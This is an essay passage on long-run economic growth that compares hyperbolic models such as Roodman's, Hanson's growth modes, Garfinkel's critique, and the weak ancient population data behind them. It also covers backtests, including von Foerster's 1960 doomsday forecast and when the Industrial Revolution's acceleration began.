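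*Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) challenges this interpretation. It uses 45 years of data on patenting by all US firms and finds that patents per unit of research input have been rising. The relationship between a firm's patent growth and its productivity growth has stayed fairly steady, which suggests that patents have not lost much of their value, as they would have if firms were patenting smaller advances. The part of firms' growth that patents don't explain has declined. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* suggests that this may be because ideas have become harder to sell.

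If Fort and colleagues are right that the productivity slowdown began outside research, estimates of φ from total productivity are too low, because they're calculated as if research had caused it. A given increase in researchers would then produce more long-run growth than Jones's figures imply. But the finding doesn't support the older theory that a constant number of researchers produces steady growth. It also gives no reason to expect higher output alone to accelerate growth, since overall productivity growth didn't rise when research spending did.

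Ideas getting harder to find doesn't rule out an explosion either. In Roodman's theoretical model, where output increases population as well as technology, machines and skills, the economy tends to explode or decay as long as φ is above −9. From US data since 1930, he estimates that φ is about −3, well above that threshold. His estimate is lower than Jones's because he measures research by spending instead of by the number of researchers. But if population growth comes from outside the model and the other settings stay the same, the threshold rises to about −1.6, so a φ of −3 is too low for an explosion and the economy can grow steadily. In this model, the demographic transition therefore makes the difference between the two outcomes, even though research is equally hard in both.

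The conclusion changes again if one estimates φ from the long GWP series instead of US data. Roodman's preferred fit implies a φ of about 0.2, which is high enough for an explosion even if output has no effect on population. The world data that favour acceleration cover twelve thousand years, but are much rougher than the eighty years of fairly good American data that favour steady growth. The American data seem more relevant to modern research, but they describe a period in which many other things were changing too.

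### Slowdown or acceleration?

If GWP determines its own growth rate, economic growth is due to accelerate enormously. Growth took thousands of years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3% a year, and then only a few hundred to reach 3%. In Roodman's fitted model, the median date for the first year of growth above 30% is 2043, with an 80% range from 2034 to 2065.

If growth depends on the number of researchers, and that number ultimately depends on population, growth can be expected to slow. Davidson thinks this is the most plausible forecast without a major change such as advanced AI. Countries can put a larger share of their people into research for a while, and Jones thinks the world has missed many talented inventors in China and India, and among women everywhere. Finding them could support growth for decades, but would only postpone the slowdown.

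The speed of the slowdown depends on φ. Jones calculates how long the growth rate of ideas would take to fall halfway from 2% to a long-run rate of 1% if the share of people in research stopped rising. It would take 14 years if φ were −2 and about 200 years if φ were 0.8, which is roughly the value for computer chips. The theory therefore allows either a sharp slowdown soon or one so gradual that people would barely notice it in their lifetimes.

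A shrinking population has a larger effect. Suppose λ is 1, φ is −2, and ideas are now growing by 1% a year, but the number of researchers falls by 1% a year indefinitely. Jones's equation then gives an eventual stock of ideas 4^(1/3), or 1.59, times today's. All future discoveries together would raise income per person by only 59%, an increase that would take 47 years under steady 1% growth.

### Was the explosion cancelled around 1960?

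According to a popular reading of the GWP record, the world was on course for an economic singularity until about 1960, when falling birth rates prevented it. The economy's doubling time had tended to shrink for thousands of years, but it stopped shrinking soon after 1960, around the time population growth peaked.

The figures partly support this. In Roodman's series, GWP grew by about 5.0% a year in the 1960s and 3.6% in the 2010s. Population growth fell from about 2.0% to 1.2% over the same period, which accounts for slightly more than half of the slowdown. The rest came from slower growth in income per person.

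The timing doesn't fit well with the idea that falling birth rates left the world with fewer inventors. Someone born in 1970 would not have started a research career until the 1990s, but growth in gross world product had already slowed markedly by the end of the 1970s. The number of researchers also rose rapidly throughout the period. The direct effect of having fewer additional workers and consumers is easier to see in the data than any effect on invention. In the richest countries, where most research took place, fertility had been falling since the late nineteenth century, so a break around 1900 in those countries would fit the theory better than a worldwide break in 1960.

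Roodman is less sure that explosive growth won't happen, because he thinks steady growth is harder to explain than acceleration. Population growth is the most natural candidate for a source of steady growth, but US population growth fell by three-quarters over two centuries while income per person kept growing at about the same rate. He therefore thinks the steady period could be a temporary departure from acceleration or a transition to slower growth.

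Jones's breakdown suggests that American income kept growing steadily as population growth slowed because education, research and employment rose and Americans could use ideas from abroad. This explanation is plausible, but it requires several unrelated changes to have added up to nearly the same growth rate for a very long time. The explanation also supports Roodman's point that the steadiness may not last.

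Theories of permanent steady growth tend to require a parameter to have an exact value. If φ is 1, a constant number of researchers produces exponential growth; if it is slightly less, growth fades, and if it is slightly more, growth explodes. Jones argues that population is a more natural source of exponential growth because people, like bacteria, reproduce in proportion to their numbers. But this explains steady growth only as long as birth rates don't fall.

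Davidson also considers a theory by the economist Pietro Peretto that doesn't require a parameter to have an exact value. In Peretto's model, a larger economy attracts new firms, which spread research more thinly and so prevent growth from accelerating. Davidson doubts it, partly because it requires the number of firms to grow faster than the population, while many markets have become more concentrated. He thinks there is about a 75% chance that population growth ultimately explains the recent period of steady growth.

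### Which series should one use?

Before 1800, output and population rose so closely together that the data can't show which of them made growth speed up. Choosing between them requires an explanation of what causes growth and evidence that the cause still operates.

Population is probably part of the cause of technological change, since people have the ideas, and Kremer's comparison of isolated regions supports the view that larger populations advance faster. But economic growth no longer increases population, so it makes little sense to extend the old hyperbolic curve. A forecaster who uses population should instead work out what demographers' projections imply for research. They imply a slowdown, and its timing depends on how far the share of people who work as researchers can still rise.

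The number of researchers is closer to the cause of technological change than the number of people, and it explains how growth could continue after birth rates fell. But the record covers less than a century, and there is no agreed definition of research. Someone who starts a company may be trying out a new idea, for example, but this effort rarely appears in research statistics. Research effort also can't keep growing at its past rate for very long, because it has been growing much faster than the population.

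Income per person best describes how well off people are, out of the four measures. Its effect on growth is ambiguous because richer people can pay for more research but have also had fewer children. The steady rise of income per person in the United States is useful for checking theories of growth, but it is a poor reason by itself to expect the same rate for another century.

Output is the right series to use if higher output leads to faster growth whether or not population rises. The slowdown since 1970 suggests that this is no longer true, but it could become true again if people could turn money into researchers as reliably as farmers once turned extra food into larger families. Davidson argues that AI systems able to do research would make this possible. But the GWP curve can't be used to predict when such systems will arrive, because it was fitted as though the feedback from output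 to growth had never stopped.

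## Was the past one smooth acceleration or a few jumps?

World growth has sped up enormously since 10,000 BCE, possibly in a few jumps rather than along a hyperbolic curve. It could have stayed at one slow rate for thousands of years, jumped to a faster rate when people took up farming, and jumped again with industry.

### Hanson's growth modes

The main model of this second kind, by the economist Robin Hanson, treats two million years of world output as a combination of growth modes, each with its own constant rate (Hanson 1998, *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*). He used 54 estimates of output, most from a series by the economist Brad De Long. The table gives his preferred model, from a May 2000 revision. The first row, which he bases on fossils, is for comparison.

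| Mode | Doubling time | Growth a year | Dominant from | Speed relative to previous mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest animal brains | 34 million years | | 550 million BCE | |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 0.0003% | 2 million BCE | 150 times |
| Farming | 909 years | 0.08% | 4856 BCE | 250 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 11.6% | 2020 CE | 140 times |

The simplest way to combine modes is to add them. A small farming economy grows inside a large hunting economy, and once farming is larger, the total grows at farming's rate. Hanson tried this first, but he needed four terms for a good fit. The extra term had a doubling time of 58 years and matched no obvious era. It seemed to be needed only because the industrial revolution was more gradual than a simple sum allows.

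He therefore switched to a formula that lets each transition be sharp or gradual. If x is the output of the old mode and y that of the new one,

total output = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

If a is 1, this is the simple sum. Differentiating the formula shows that the economy's growth rate is a weighted average of the two modes' rates, with a weight of y^a / (x^a + y^a) on the new mode. Hanson estimates that a was 2.4 for the transition to farming. A new mode a tenth the size of the old one then has a weight of only 0.4%, and it has almost no effect on growth until it is nearly as large as the old one. For the transition to industry he estimates 0.094, which gives a weight of 45% at the same relative size. Hanson interprets the difference as arising because farmers and hunters competed for the same land, whereas better farming released workers for industry.

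The model fits his data with an average error of 1.7%. The best simple hyperbola has an error of 10% and reaches infinity in 2004.

The date of 2020 for industry looks odd. The industrial term overtakes the farming term in that year, so the two have equal weight and the world economy should grow at nearly 6% a year, about half of industry's full rate. Actual growth in 2019 was about 3%. Part of the gap comes from De Long's data, which include an extra quadrupling of output between 1800 and 2000 to allow for better and more varied goods, adding about 0.7 percentage points a year to growth. Most of the gap remains, so the slowdown since 1970 is a problem for Hanson's preferred model as well as for the hyperbolic one.

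### A forecast from two or three cases

To predict the next mode, Hanson assumes that it will speed up growth by a factor similar to those of earlier modes. Dividing industry's doubling time of 6.3 years by each of the three ratios in the table gives doubling times of 2.1, 1.3 and 2.3 weeks. He calls this "a remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate." In his illustration, a new mode first has a noticeable effect in 2041, when it raises the growth rate by 6% of its previous value. Within six years, the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years.

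The precision is misleading. Only two of the three ratios involve an economic transition on both sides, since the first compares human populations with animal brains. The agreement also depends on the choice of formula. The simple sum of four terms fits almost as well, with an average error of 1.8%, but its ratios put the next doubling time anywhere from about three weeks to four years.

The date is even less certain. If industry multiplied world output by as much as hunting or farming did before giving way, the next mode should have arrived in 1976 or 1996. Counting only the growth of the industrial term after it becomes dominant gives 2067 or 2075. Other variants give dates as late as 2162. When Hanson refitted his preferred model to data that stopped in 1900, industry's doubling time hardly changed, but the date it became dominant moved from 2020 to 2060. He concluded that the model estimates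 growth rates better than dates. By the final version, in December 2000, he wrote only that the record "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century, with a doubling time of days.

### Garfinkel's case against the hyperbola

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Ben Garfinkel (2020) asks whether there is any sign of hyperbolic growth before the industrial revolution. Growth may have been speeding up ever since people began farming, or something may have changed in the few centuries around the industrial revolution that moved growth from a slow regime to a fast one.

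Data from after growth sped up can't do much to distinguish a smooth acceleration from a few jumps. If an economy didn't grow at all until 1700 and then grew by a steady 2% a year, fitting the hyperbolic equation to the whole period would still give a positive scale effect, B. Garfinkel therefore started with population estimates for 10,000 BCE and added later ones step by step. B was not significantly above zero until the data extended to about 1750. With data up to 1700, its confidence interval ran from roughly −0.2 to 0.5.

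The result depends on how one treats the long early periods. When Garfinkel gave more weight to longer intervals, B was significantly above zero for most of the record, which suggests acceleration. But this was mostly due to one observation, the growth between 10,000 and 5000 BCE, which roughly corresponds to the first move to farming. Without it, the sign of acceleration again disappeared until around the industrial revolution.

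Garfinkel also looked at archaeological evidence. More people leave behind more bones and charcoal, so the number of finds radiocarbon-dated to each period is a rough index of population. Archaeologists adjust the counts because older remains have had longer to disappear. In most of the regional graphs he examined, population surges within a few thousand years and then levels off or declines. The studies often attribute the surge to the start of intensive farming. Growth during these surges was about as fast as the usual estimates for the world between 1 and 1500 CE, which is hard to reconcile with a steady acceleration over the whole period.

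This evidence also has weaknesses. Garfinkel read the patterns from published graphs without doing any statistical analysis, and he thought there was about a one-in-three chance that radiocarbon counts are useless for this purpose. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who replied to him, doubted that the counts can track population while people are changing how they live and what they leave behind. He also pointed out that the surges come at different times in different places, and that some of the regions had farming well before their surge. If archaeologists date "intensive" farming by when population took off, intensive farming can't independently explain the takeoff.

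Other radiocarbon work also casts doubt on Hanson's modes. Bettinger (2016), in *Prehistoric hunter–gatherer population growth rates rival those of agriculturalists*, discusses a study of Wyoming and Colorado between 13,000 and 6,000 years ago. Hunter-gatherer populations there grew about as fast as farming populations over thousands of years. In Hanson's model, the farming economy grew about 250 times faster than the hunting economy. Both findings could be right if hunter-gatherer populations grew quickly in some periods and shrank in others, but then hunting had no constant growth rate.

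Garfinkel thinks the most likely alternative to hyperbolic growth is that growth in each era was a "hard-to-characterize mess" with a rough upper limit. Foragers who moved from camp to camp could accumulate few possessions. Farmers could build up herds and cleared land, but they still depended on plants and animals for nearly all their energy. On this view, the limit rose when people took up farming and again when they industrialised, and no simple curve describes growth in between.

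### What would count as a good fit?

In the discussion of Garfinkel's essay, David Roodman replied that the essay focused on the wrong value of B. Garfinkel had mostly tested whether B equals 1, as in Kremer's simple model, but growth is hyperbolic for any B above zero. Roodman's estimate of B for population is 0.56, just above the top of Garfinkel's interval. The test is therefore good evidence against Kremer's value but can barely distinguish Roodman's value from zero. Garfinkel accepted that whether B exceeds zero is the more important question.

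Roodman also argued that saying a curve fits the data means little without an explicit model of the errors. Any curve, even the outline of the Manhattan skyline, fits any data if the errors can be whatever is left over. Statisticians usually require the errors to be independent of one another. For example, if someone fits a curve that levels off in 1950 while the real population keeps rising, every later error has the same sign, which shows that the curve has the wrong shape. Roodman thinks Hanson's paper, like most of this literature, never addresses this systematically.

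Roodman wanted to know whether the apparent jumps could be noise around a smooth acceleration. For each date, he calculated where actual output fell within the range his model predicted from the previous observation. If the model were right, these positions would be scattered at random. Instead, they climb steadily through 1820, 1870 and 1913, and fall steadily from 1960. The versions of the model that use annual data after 1950 fail both of his statistical checks. His preferred version passes one, perhaps only because it has fewer observations. Within his model, noise could not explain the jumps, and he now finds it quite plausible that growth accelerates in episodes.

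### Is one curve simpler than three?

Christiano defended the smooth curve as simpler. Hanson's preferred model has eight adjustable numbers: a level and a growth rate for each of three modes, plus two values of a. Roodman's has four, including one for the size of the random shocks. A model with more adjustable numbers can fit more histories, so a close fit is weaker evidence for it. Christiano also thinks three plain exponentials fit terribly after 1500, where the data are much better than for earlier periods.

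Garfinkel answered that a change of growth regime wouldn't have to look like one exponential replacing another, especially when it spread unevenly across the world. The years after 1500 were also unusual because potatoes and maize from the Americas let people in Europe and China farm land that had been of little use, which raised populations in a way unlikely to happen again.

They also disagreed about how technology normally improves. Christiano saw continuous improvement in most industries, such as manufacturing, batteries and computer chips, where people learn by doing and build on earlier work. Another participant saw a series of S-curves, in which someone finds a method that works, progress is rapid for a while, and then it levels off. The economic historian Anton Howes made a related point about adoption. The first farms to replace the plough with the tractor may gain a great deal and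 later ones less, until every farm has a tractor and the gains stop. An economy grows steadily only if there are always new gains of this kind.

But many small S-curves can add up to a smooth line, so we can't infer the path of the whole economy from the pattern within industries. Christiano suggested that apparent jumps occur when a fast-growing group becomes a large part of the world. Such a jump can be sudden in one place but gradual in the world total. Economic history has many examples of this. *Ten Thousand Years of Prehistory* points out that while the people of Abu Hureyra, an early farming site, were growing cereals, almost everyone else was still hunting and gathering.

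### Where the ancient numbers come from

The data are too poor to settle this argument by fitting curves. Most of the long series derive from McEvedy and Jones's *Atlas of World Population History* (1978). Kremer and Roodman both use it. According to What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023), Maddison also drew heavily on it for the years before 1500. De Long based his output series on Kremer's population figures, and Hanson based his on De Long's. According to Roodman, published estimates of world population rarely differ by more than 30%, but this agreement is weak evidence that they are accurate when researchers have copied and adjusted one another's figures.

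In *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World* (2021), the economic historian Timothy Guinnane examined how the atlas arrived at its numbers and found that many are little more than guesses. For Burma, McEvedy and Jones cite a count of houses in 1783 and colonial censuses from 1871 onwards, yet they give populations back to 400 BCE. They assign the same growth between the years 1 and 1000 to 35% of countries. They also often estimated a population from what they thought the local economy could support, so their figures are a poor independent measure of economic growth.

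McEvedy and Jones's world population estimate for 1 CE is especially problematic. They defended it over an earlier author's higher figure partly because it "fits better on the sort of exponentially rising curve" that they believed population had followed. Anyone who uses it to infer the shape of the curve is therefore partly recovering their assumption.

The population estimate for 1 CE largely determines whether growth seems to have accelerated during the farming era. In Roodman's series, population grows by 0.037% a year from 10,000 BCE to 1 CE, rising from 4 million to 168 million, and then by 0.064% a year to reach 438 million in 1500. If the population in 1 CE were actually 237 million, both rates would be 0.041% and the acceleration would vanish. That figure is 41% higher than Roodman's, well within the 75% margin of error for that date. Christiano provisionally accepted that the figures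 for 1 to 1500 are too unreliable to show an acceleration. He didn't think this favoured jumps, because it also removes some of the evidence against a smooth curve.

The evidence for Hanson's hunting mode is worse. It depends mainly on two early population figures. The first, about ten thousand people two million years ago, comes from genetics. Roodman notes that it describes the breeding population from which people today descend, which may be far smaller than the number then alive. The second, half a million people between 1 million and 500,000 BCE, appears to be an arithmetical mistake, because multiplying the area by the population density in the original source gives 9.65 million. That is more than twice the usual estimate for 10,000 BCE, so on those figures the population would have shrunk during the hunting era.

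Roodman instead uses older population guesses that begin with 125,000 people in 1 million BCE. They imply an average doubling time of about 200,000 years, close to Hanson's. Average growth had to be very slow, because there were still only a few million people after a million years, but that doesn't show that growth was steady.

### What happens when the data shift

Roodman's forecast hardly changes when he alters the ancient data, which may seem surprising given these problems. He reran his preferred model with every GWP figure lowered in line with its uncertainty, which cut the earliest figures by 63% and the latest by 1%. He then raised the figures in the same way, which multiplied the earliest by 2.7.

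| Data, from 10,000 BCE | B | Median explosion year |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred series | 0.55 | 2047 |
| Early figures lowered | 0.49 | 2050 |
| Early figures raised | 0.62 | 2043 |
| Preferred series, stopping in 2000 | 0.60 | 2031 |
| De Long's series, stopping in 2000 | 0.52 | 2022 |

De Long's series makes a larger difference. He estimated ancient incomes from population growth, using a relationship that held between the early nineteenth century and about the Second World War. Roodman doubts that it applies to earlier times. De Long's method produces a substantial rise in average income between 1 and 1000 CE, where Maddison later estimated a slight fall. His series gives a lower B, which would normally delay the explosion, but the date is earlier, probably because his adjustment for better goods makes modern growth faster.

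Stopping the preferred series in 2000 instead of 2019 brings the predicted explosion forward by 16 years, more than any of the changes to the early figures does. The forecast is robust to errors in ancient data because it depends mainly on modern data, so its robustness is not evidence that growth was accelerating before 1700. The reruns also bend the whole series smoothly in one direction, so they don't test what happens if the figure for 1 CE is too low while its neighbours are right.

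### What turns on the answer

In Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, Karnofsky argues that Hanson's modes, which describe past growth as a few jumps rather than a hyperbola, also imply a dramatic acceleration this century, although he admits there is no strong reason to expect the modes to follow a regular pattern. If they did, the result would be much like a hyperbola. If each mode's doubling time were 150 times shorter than the last, a mode with a doubling time of two weeks would be followed by one of about two hours, and then one of under a minute. If each mode also lasted for a similar number of doublings, infinitely many modes would fit into a finite time. Roodman made the same point in reply to Garfinkel.

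Garfinkel thinks two past jumps make another more likely than not, but he considers this a weaker reason to expect one than a hyperbolic trend would be. How soon it might come depends on whether one counts in years or in doublings of output. Two jumps in twelve thousand years is one every 6,000 years, or a chance of less than 2% per century. But in Hanson's model, hunting and farming each lasted for about eight or nine doublings. At today's pace of one doubling every 18 years or so, eight doublings take less than 150 years. Christiano prefers to count in doublings because he thinks a faster-growing economy also changes faster. Two jumps are too few to show which method is right.

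Neither method explains why a jump happens. In Hanson's simple sum, every mode is present from the start and takes time to become visible. This can't be literally true, because an industrial economy that doubled every 15 years and became dominant in 1903 would have been about 10^239 times smaller in 10,000 BCE, far less than the output of one person. Hanson suggests instead that a new mode may become possible only when the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology. In that case size still matters, but growth speeds up in jumps instead of smoothly, and nobody can tell from the size of one jump how far away the next one is.

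Historians look for causes outside the growth figures. Garfinkel summarises the economic historian Robert Allen's account, in which expanding trade raised English wages while coal stayed cheap, so it paid to invent machines that saved labour. Someone with perfect figures for world output, but no information about wages or coal, would have missed this. Hanson suggests looking inside the economy for something that already grows at the next mode's pace. The number of scientific journals, for instance, has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world output took around a century to double. But many things grow faster than the economy for a while, and Hanson notes that nearly all of them slow down before they change its overall growth rate.

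## Would growth models have foreseen the earlier transitions?

Hyperbolas and growth modes both describe the past fairly well, as expected of models fitted to past data. A backtest is a fairer test. The forecaster hides all the data after some date, fits the model to the rest, and compares the next observation with the model's prediction. If the model gives a probability for each outcome, the comparison produces a p-value, which is the chance of a result at least as extreme as the real one if the model were correct.

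### The view from 1700

Roodman backtested his hyperbolic model on each observation of gross world product in turn. He fitted the model only to the earlier observations, simulated 10,000 possible futures, and noted where the actual figure fell among them. For the earliest dates there were so few data that the fitting often failed, and it became stable only around 1500. The test therefore covers industrialisation and what followed it, but not the rise of farming.

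Roodman reported in the discussion of Garfinkel's essay that, with data up to 1700, the model gives world output in 1820 a p-value of about 0.1. Output was higher than the model predicted, but not by enough to reject the model at the usual 0.05 threshold. A mild p-value can also mean that the forecast was vague, since a wide range of predictions is hard to contradict. Output stayed high relative to the predictions throughout the first century of industrialisation, but it has been low relative to them since 1960.

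Used in 1700, the model would have correctly predicted that growth would speed up, but it would have been much less accurate about when. The fitted equation without its random term gives a rough idea of the error. Starting from the size of the world economy in 1700, it predicts growth reaching 2% a year in about 2062. Actual growth averaged 2.1% between 1870 and 1913, so the equation is about a century and a half late, even though its parameters were fitted to data through 2019.

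The predicted explosion date also changes with the starting year. The equation reaches infinity in about 2141 when started from the economy of 1820, 2068 from 1913, 2032 from 1980, and 2044 from 2019. If the world had followed the curve, all four dates would be the same.

### Doomsday on a Friday

The 1960 forecast of infinite population on Friday 13 November 2026 was the work of Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot at the University of Illinois. They reasoned that fruit flies in a bottle compete, so crowding slows their growth, whereas people talk to one another and cooperate, so a larger population copes better with nature and grows faster. They fitted this idea to 24 estimates of world population covering two thousand years and got

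population = 179 billion / (2026.87 − year)^0.99

Because the exponent is almost 1, population roughly doubles each time the wait until the predicted date halves. The decimal .87 puts that date in mid-November, with a margin of error of five and a half years either way. The choice of Friday the 13th was partly showmanship. IBTimes UK's *End of the World Prediction* notes that 13 November was also von Foerster's birthday, and TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960) reported that he did not really expect an infinite number of people.

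The three also offered something like a backtest. They wrote that Charlemagne could have predicted the date of doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30, each using the population evidence of the time. The table compares their curve with the population figures in Roodman's series.

| Year | Curve (billions) | Actual (billions) | Curve's growth a year since row above | Actual growth a year since row above |
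|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 2.4 | 2.5 | | |
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.4% | 1.9% |
| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.7 | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 2.4% | 1.7% |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 | 3.2% | 1.4% |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 6.9 | 4.7% | 1.2% |
| 2019 | 23.2 | 7.6 | 8.7% | 1.2% |

The forecast looked good for thirty years, as population was above the predicted curve until about 1993. In *Papers on World Population*, Umpleby lists two follow-ups in *Science*: James Serrin's "Is Doomsday on Target?" (1975) and his own "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" (1987).

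By 1987, though, the forecast had already failed on the measure that mattered, the growth rate. The curve called for growth of about 2.5% a year, and the world's population was growing by about 1.7%. Population was still above the curve only because it had started above it. Anyone who checked the growth rate could have seen the problem years before population fell below the forecast. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, in Popular Science's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026), says that von Foerster "got the picture right just as that picture ceased to be right." Population growth peaked within a decade of von Foerster's 1960 article.

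Demographers had objected from the start. According to The Week's *Why scientists in 1960s predicted world would end on Friday* (2026), they noted that the population can't double in less than the nine months it takes to make a baby. Harold Dorn predicted in 1962 that events would show the forecast to be unreliable in record time. He was too hasty, since the curve stayed within about 12% of the real figure until the 1990s. The point about babies was correct but did not explain why the forecast failed. The population fell behind the curve when the curve required growth of only a little over 2% a year, close to what the world had managed in the 1960s. No physical limit was near, but people had started having smaller families.

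Von Foerster and his colleagues had recommended cutting the birth rate to about half, and it is now less than half of what it was in 1960. Their article probably doesn't deserve the credit, because families in Europe had been shrinking since the nineteenth century. When the predicted doomsday came, the world population was about 8.3 billion. Hindustan Times' *Doomsday predictions have value, even if they're wrong* (2026) describes a conference held in Vienna to mark the day.

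Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, refitted the curve with data from 10,000 BCE to 2023. He finds that population at first grew exponentially, doubling about every 1,400 years, then gradually accelerated, and became hyperbolic only around 1700. His fit to the hyperbolic era gives a singularity in 2030, very close to the original date. But the late start of hyperbolic growth undermines the claim about Charlemagne and Elizabeth I. The pattern had held for less than three hundred years rather than the two thousand it seemed to, so they would have had no hyperbola to extend.

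Yakovenko now predicts that population will peak in 2030, a forecast that can soon be tested. Population was still growing by more than 1% a year in 2019, and the United Nations expects it to peak in the 2080s.

### Betting that nothing changes

A forecaster could also ignore theory and assume that growth will continue at its recent rate. The table applies this rule to Roodman's GWP series at five dates, using average growth since the earlier date in brackets. The hyperbolic column uses Roodman's equation without the random term. This equation has an unfair advantage because he fitted it to the whole record.

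| Forecast made in | For | Constant growth ($ billion) | Hyperbola ($ billion) | Actual ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1700 (rate since 1500) | 1820 | 500 | 690 | 741 |
| 1820 (since 1700) | 1913 | 1,200 | 1,400 | 2,767 |
| 1913 (since 1870) | 1960 | 7,400 | 5,300 | 8,407 |
| 1960 (since 1950) | 2010 | 83,000 | 43,000 | 53,704 |
| 1980 (since 1970) | 2019 | 87,000 | 246,000 | 73,640 |

A constant-growth forecast made in 1820 would have been much too low, because growth was about to speed up. The hyperbola did little better, predicting only half of 1913 output even with two centuries of hindsight built in. For forecasts starting in 1980, constant growth was 18% too high and the hyperbola was too high by a factor of more than three. For population, extending the 1950s growth rate from 1960 would have predicted 9.1 billion people in 2019, which is 1.5 billion too many, while von Foerster's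 curve was too high by more than 15 billion.

The 1960 row shows that assuming constant growth can also produce overestimates. *Long-run evolution of the global economy* (2016) makes the same comparison with a different output series. Extending the growth of the 1950s gives 4.0% a year for the first decade of this century, compared with an observed 2.6%. The paper's own model, which relates current output to the sum of all past output, gives 2.8% when it starts from the conditions of 1960. That is close to the observed figure for a fifty-year projection, but the modeller already knew the outcome.

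In a January 2001 essay, the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil argued that accelerating technology would push American economic growth past 3.5% a year, which policymakers then treated as a speed limit. He also expected recessions to be shallow and short. *Kurzweilomics Revisited* (2026), a post from the Foundation for American Innovation, interprets the forecast as starting around 2002 and finds that growth exceeded 3.5% in only two of the years up to 2024. Those were 2004, during the housing boom, and 2021, during the recovery from the pandemic. The deepest recession since the 1930s came between those two years.

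Kurzweil left the crucial paragraph out of later reprints. Yet computers improved enormously over those years, much as he had predicted. He was wrong to infer faster growth from better computers, and he had no tested model linking the two.

In the table, constant growth came closer than the hyperbola for only two of the five dates, 1913 and 1980, although the hyperbola had the benefit of hindsight. Even with a better score, constant growth would not be useful for predicting transitions, because it assumes that there won't be any.

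### Could anyone see the Industrial Revolution in the figures?

All of these backtests give the forecaster an unrealistic advantage because they use figures that economists reconstructed much later. Nobody in 1800 knew Britain's GDP, let alone the world's, and wages were among the few relevant numbers that people could observe.

Wages were a misleading guide to productivity, because the fall in population after the Black Death would have raised them even without better farming. Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, separate this effect from productivity growth in England between 1250 and 1870. They find no productivity growth before 1600, growth of 2% a decade from 1600 to 1800, and growth of 5% a decade from 1810 to 1860.

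These growth rates are tiny. At 2% a decade, productivity takes 350 years to double, and at 5% it takes 142. The acceleration from one to the other added only 0.3 percentage points a year, so a bad harvest that cut output by 5% would hide about seventeen years of the difference. Wages did not reflect the rise in productivity either, because rapid population growth held them down through the eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries. English productivity had been growing for almost two hundred years when Malthus published his essay on population in 1798.

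Even with hindsight, the date of the acceleration is hard to fix. The first version of the same study, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *When Did Growth Begin?* (2021), estimated that productivity grew by 4% a decade from 1600 to 1810, then accelerated rapidly. Another draft of *When Did Growth Begin?* put growth at 3% a decade until 1760 and 6% from 1770. The same three economists, studying the same country, moved the acceleration by forty years between versions but kept the start of growth at 1600.

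Slides from 2022 by Bouscasse and colleagues list other measures, which give different dates. Real wages show no trend before about 1800, the share of people living in towns began to diverge between countries after 1500, and one reconstruction of English GDP per person has it growing since 1270. The slides also include the "revisionist" view, developed by Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley from the early 1980s, that British output rose much more gradually than in the sudden take-off earlier historians had described. The rise was gradual because the famous industries were small to begin with. An industry that makes up 2% of the economy and grows by 10% a year adds only 0.2 percentage points to total growth.

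Bouscasse and colleagues attribute much of the faster growth in output to the falling importance of land rather than to faster productivity growth. If land accounts for a third of production, doubling the number of workers with no new land raises output by 59%, compared with 78% if land accounts for only a sixth. Because the English population was growing fast, a shift from fields to workshops raised total output even where nobody worked more efficiently. A forecaster who watched total output would have seen the acceleration but not its cause, and one who watched only productivity would have missed part of the acceleration.

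Governments now publish output every quarter, so a modern transition would be easier to detect, though still not immediately. FAI's post fits a simple statistical model to US growth since late 2020 and calculates the range that would contain 99% of quarters if nothing had changed. Growth at an annual rate of 10% in a single quarter would fall well outside that range, but 5% would not.

### Theories that produce a transition

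Some economists have built models in which an industrial revolution happens by itself. Roodman considers the "unified growth theory" of Oded Galor and David Weil (2000) perhaps the most comprehensive. It starts in a Malthusian world where population grows slowly and a larger population brings faster technical progress. When progress becomes fast enough, education becomes worthwhile, because educated people cope better with change. Parents respond by spending more on each child's schooling, and educated children speed up progress further. At first, families also use their higher incomes to have more children. Later they choose to have fewer, better-educated children, population growth falls, and income per person climbs steadily.

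One mechanism thus produces stagnation, industrialisation and small families in the right order. The trigger is the rate of technological change, which can rise slowly for centuries with little visible effect on incomes.

Gary Hansen and Edward Prescott's *Malthus to Solow* (2002) uses a simpler device. Producers can choose between an old technology that needs land and a new one that needs only workers and capital. The new one exists from the start, but it is too inefficient to be worth using. The cost of making one unit with it is

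cost = (1/A) × (r/θ)^θ × (w/(1−θ))^(1−θ)

where A is the productivity of the new technology, r is the cost of hiring capital, w is the wage and θ is capital's share of production. In the Malthusian era population growth keeps wages from rising for long, and r is steady too. A grows at a constant rate, so the cost keeps falling. Once it drops below the price of the product, producers begin to switch, land matters less and less, and growth settles at a new, faster rate.

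The transition is inevitable in this model, and its date depends on the initial value of A. If the new method initially costs four times as much as the product sells for, and its productivity grows by 0.5% a year, producers will adopt it after 278 years. If it initially costs five times the selling price, they will adopt it after 323 years. Forecasting the date would have required knowing the efficiency of a technology that nobody was using. Like Hanson's industrial mode, the technology has almost no visible effect on output until shortly before it becomes dominant.

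Hansen and Prescott knew roughly when industrialisation took place, as did everyone else who has built such a model. Roodman cites thirteen papers from the decade after 1995 that reproduce the industrial revolution using some version of two ways of producing. Other models include a role for luck or epidemics. They can't all be right about the cause, but they all reproduce the same event because a modeller who is free to choose the starting values can usually make a transition occur near 1800, so getting the date right isn't a prediction.

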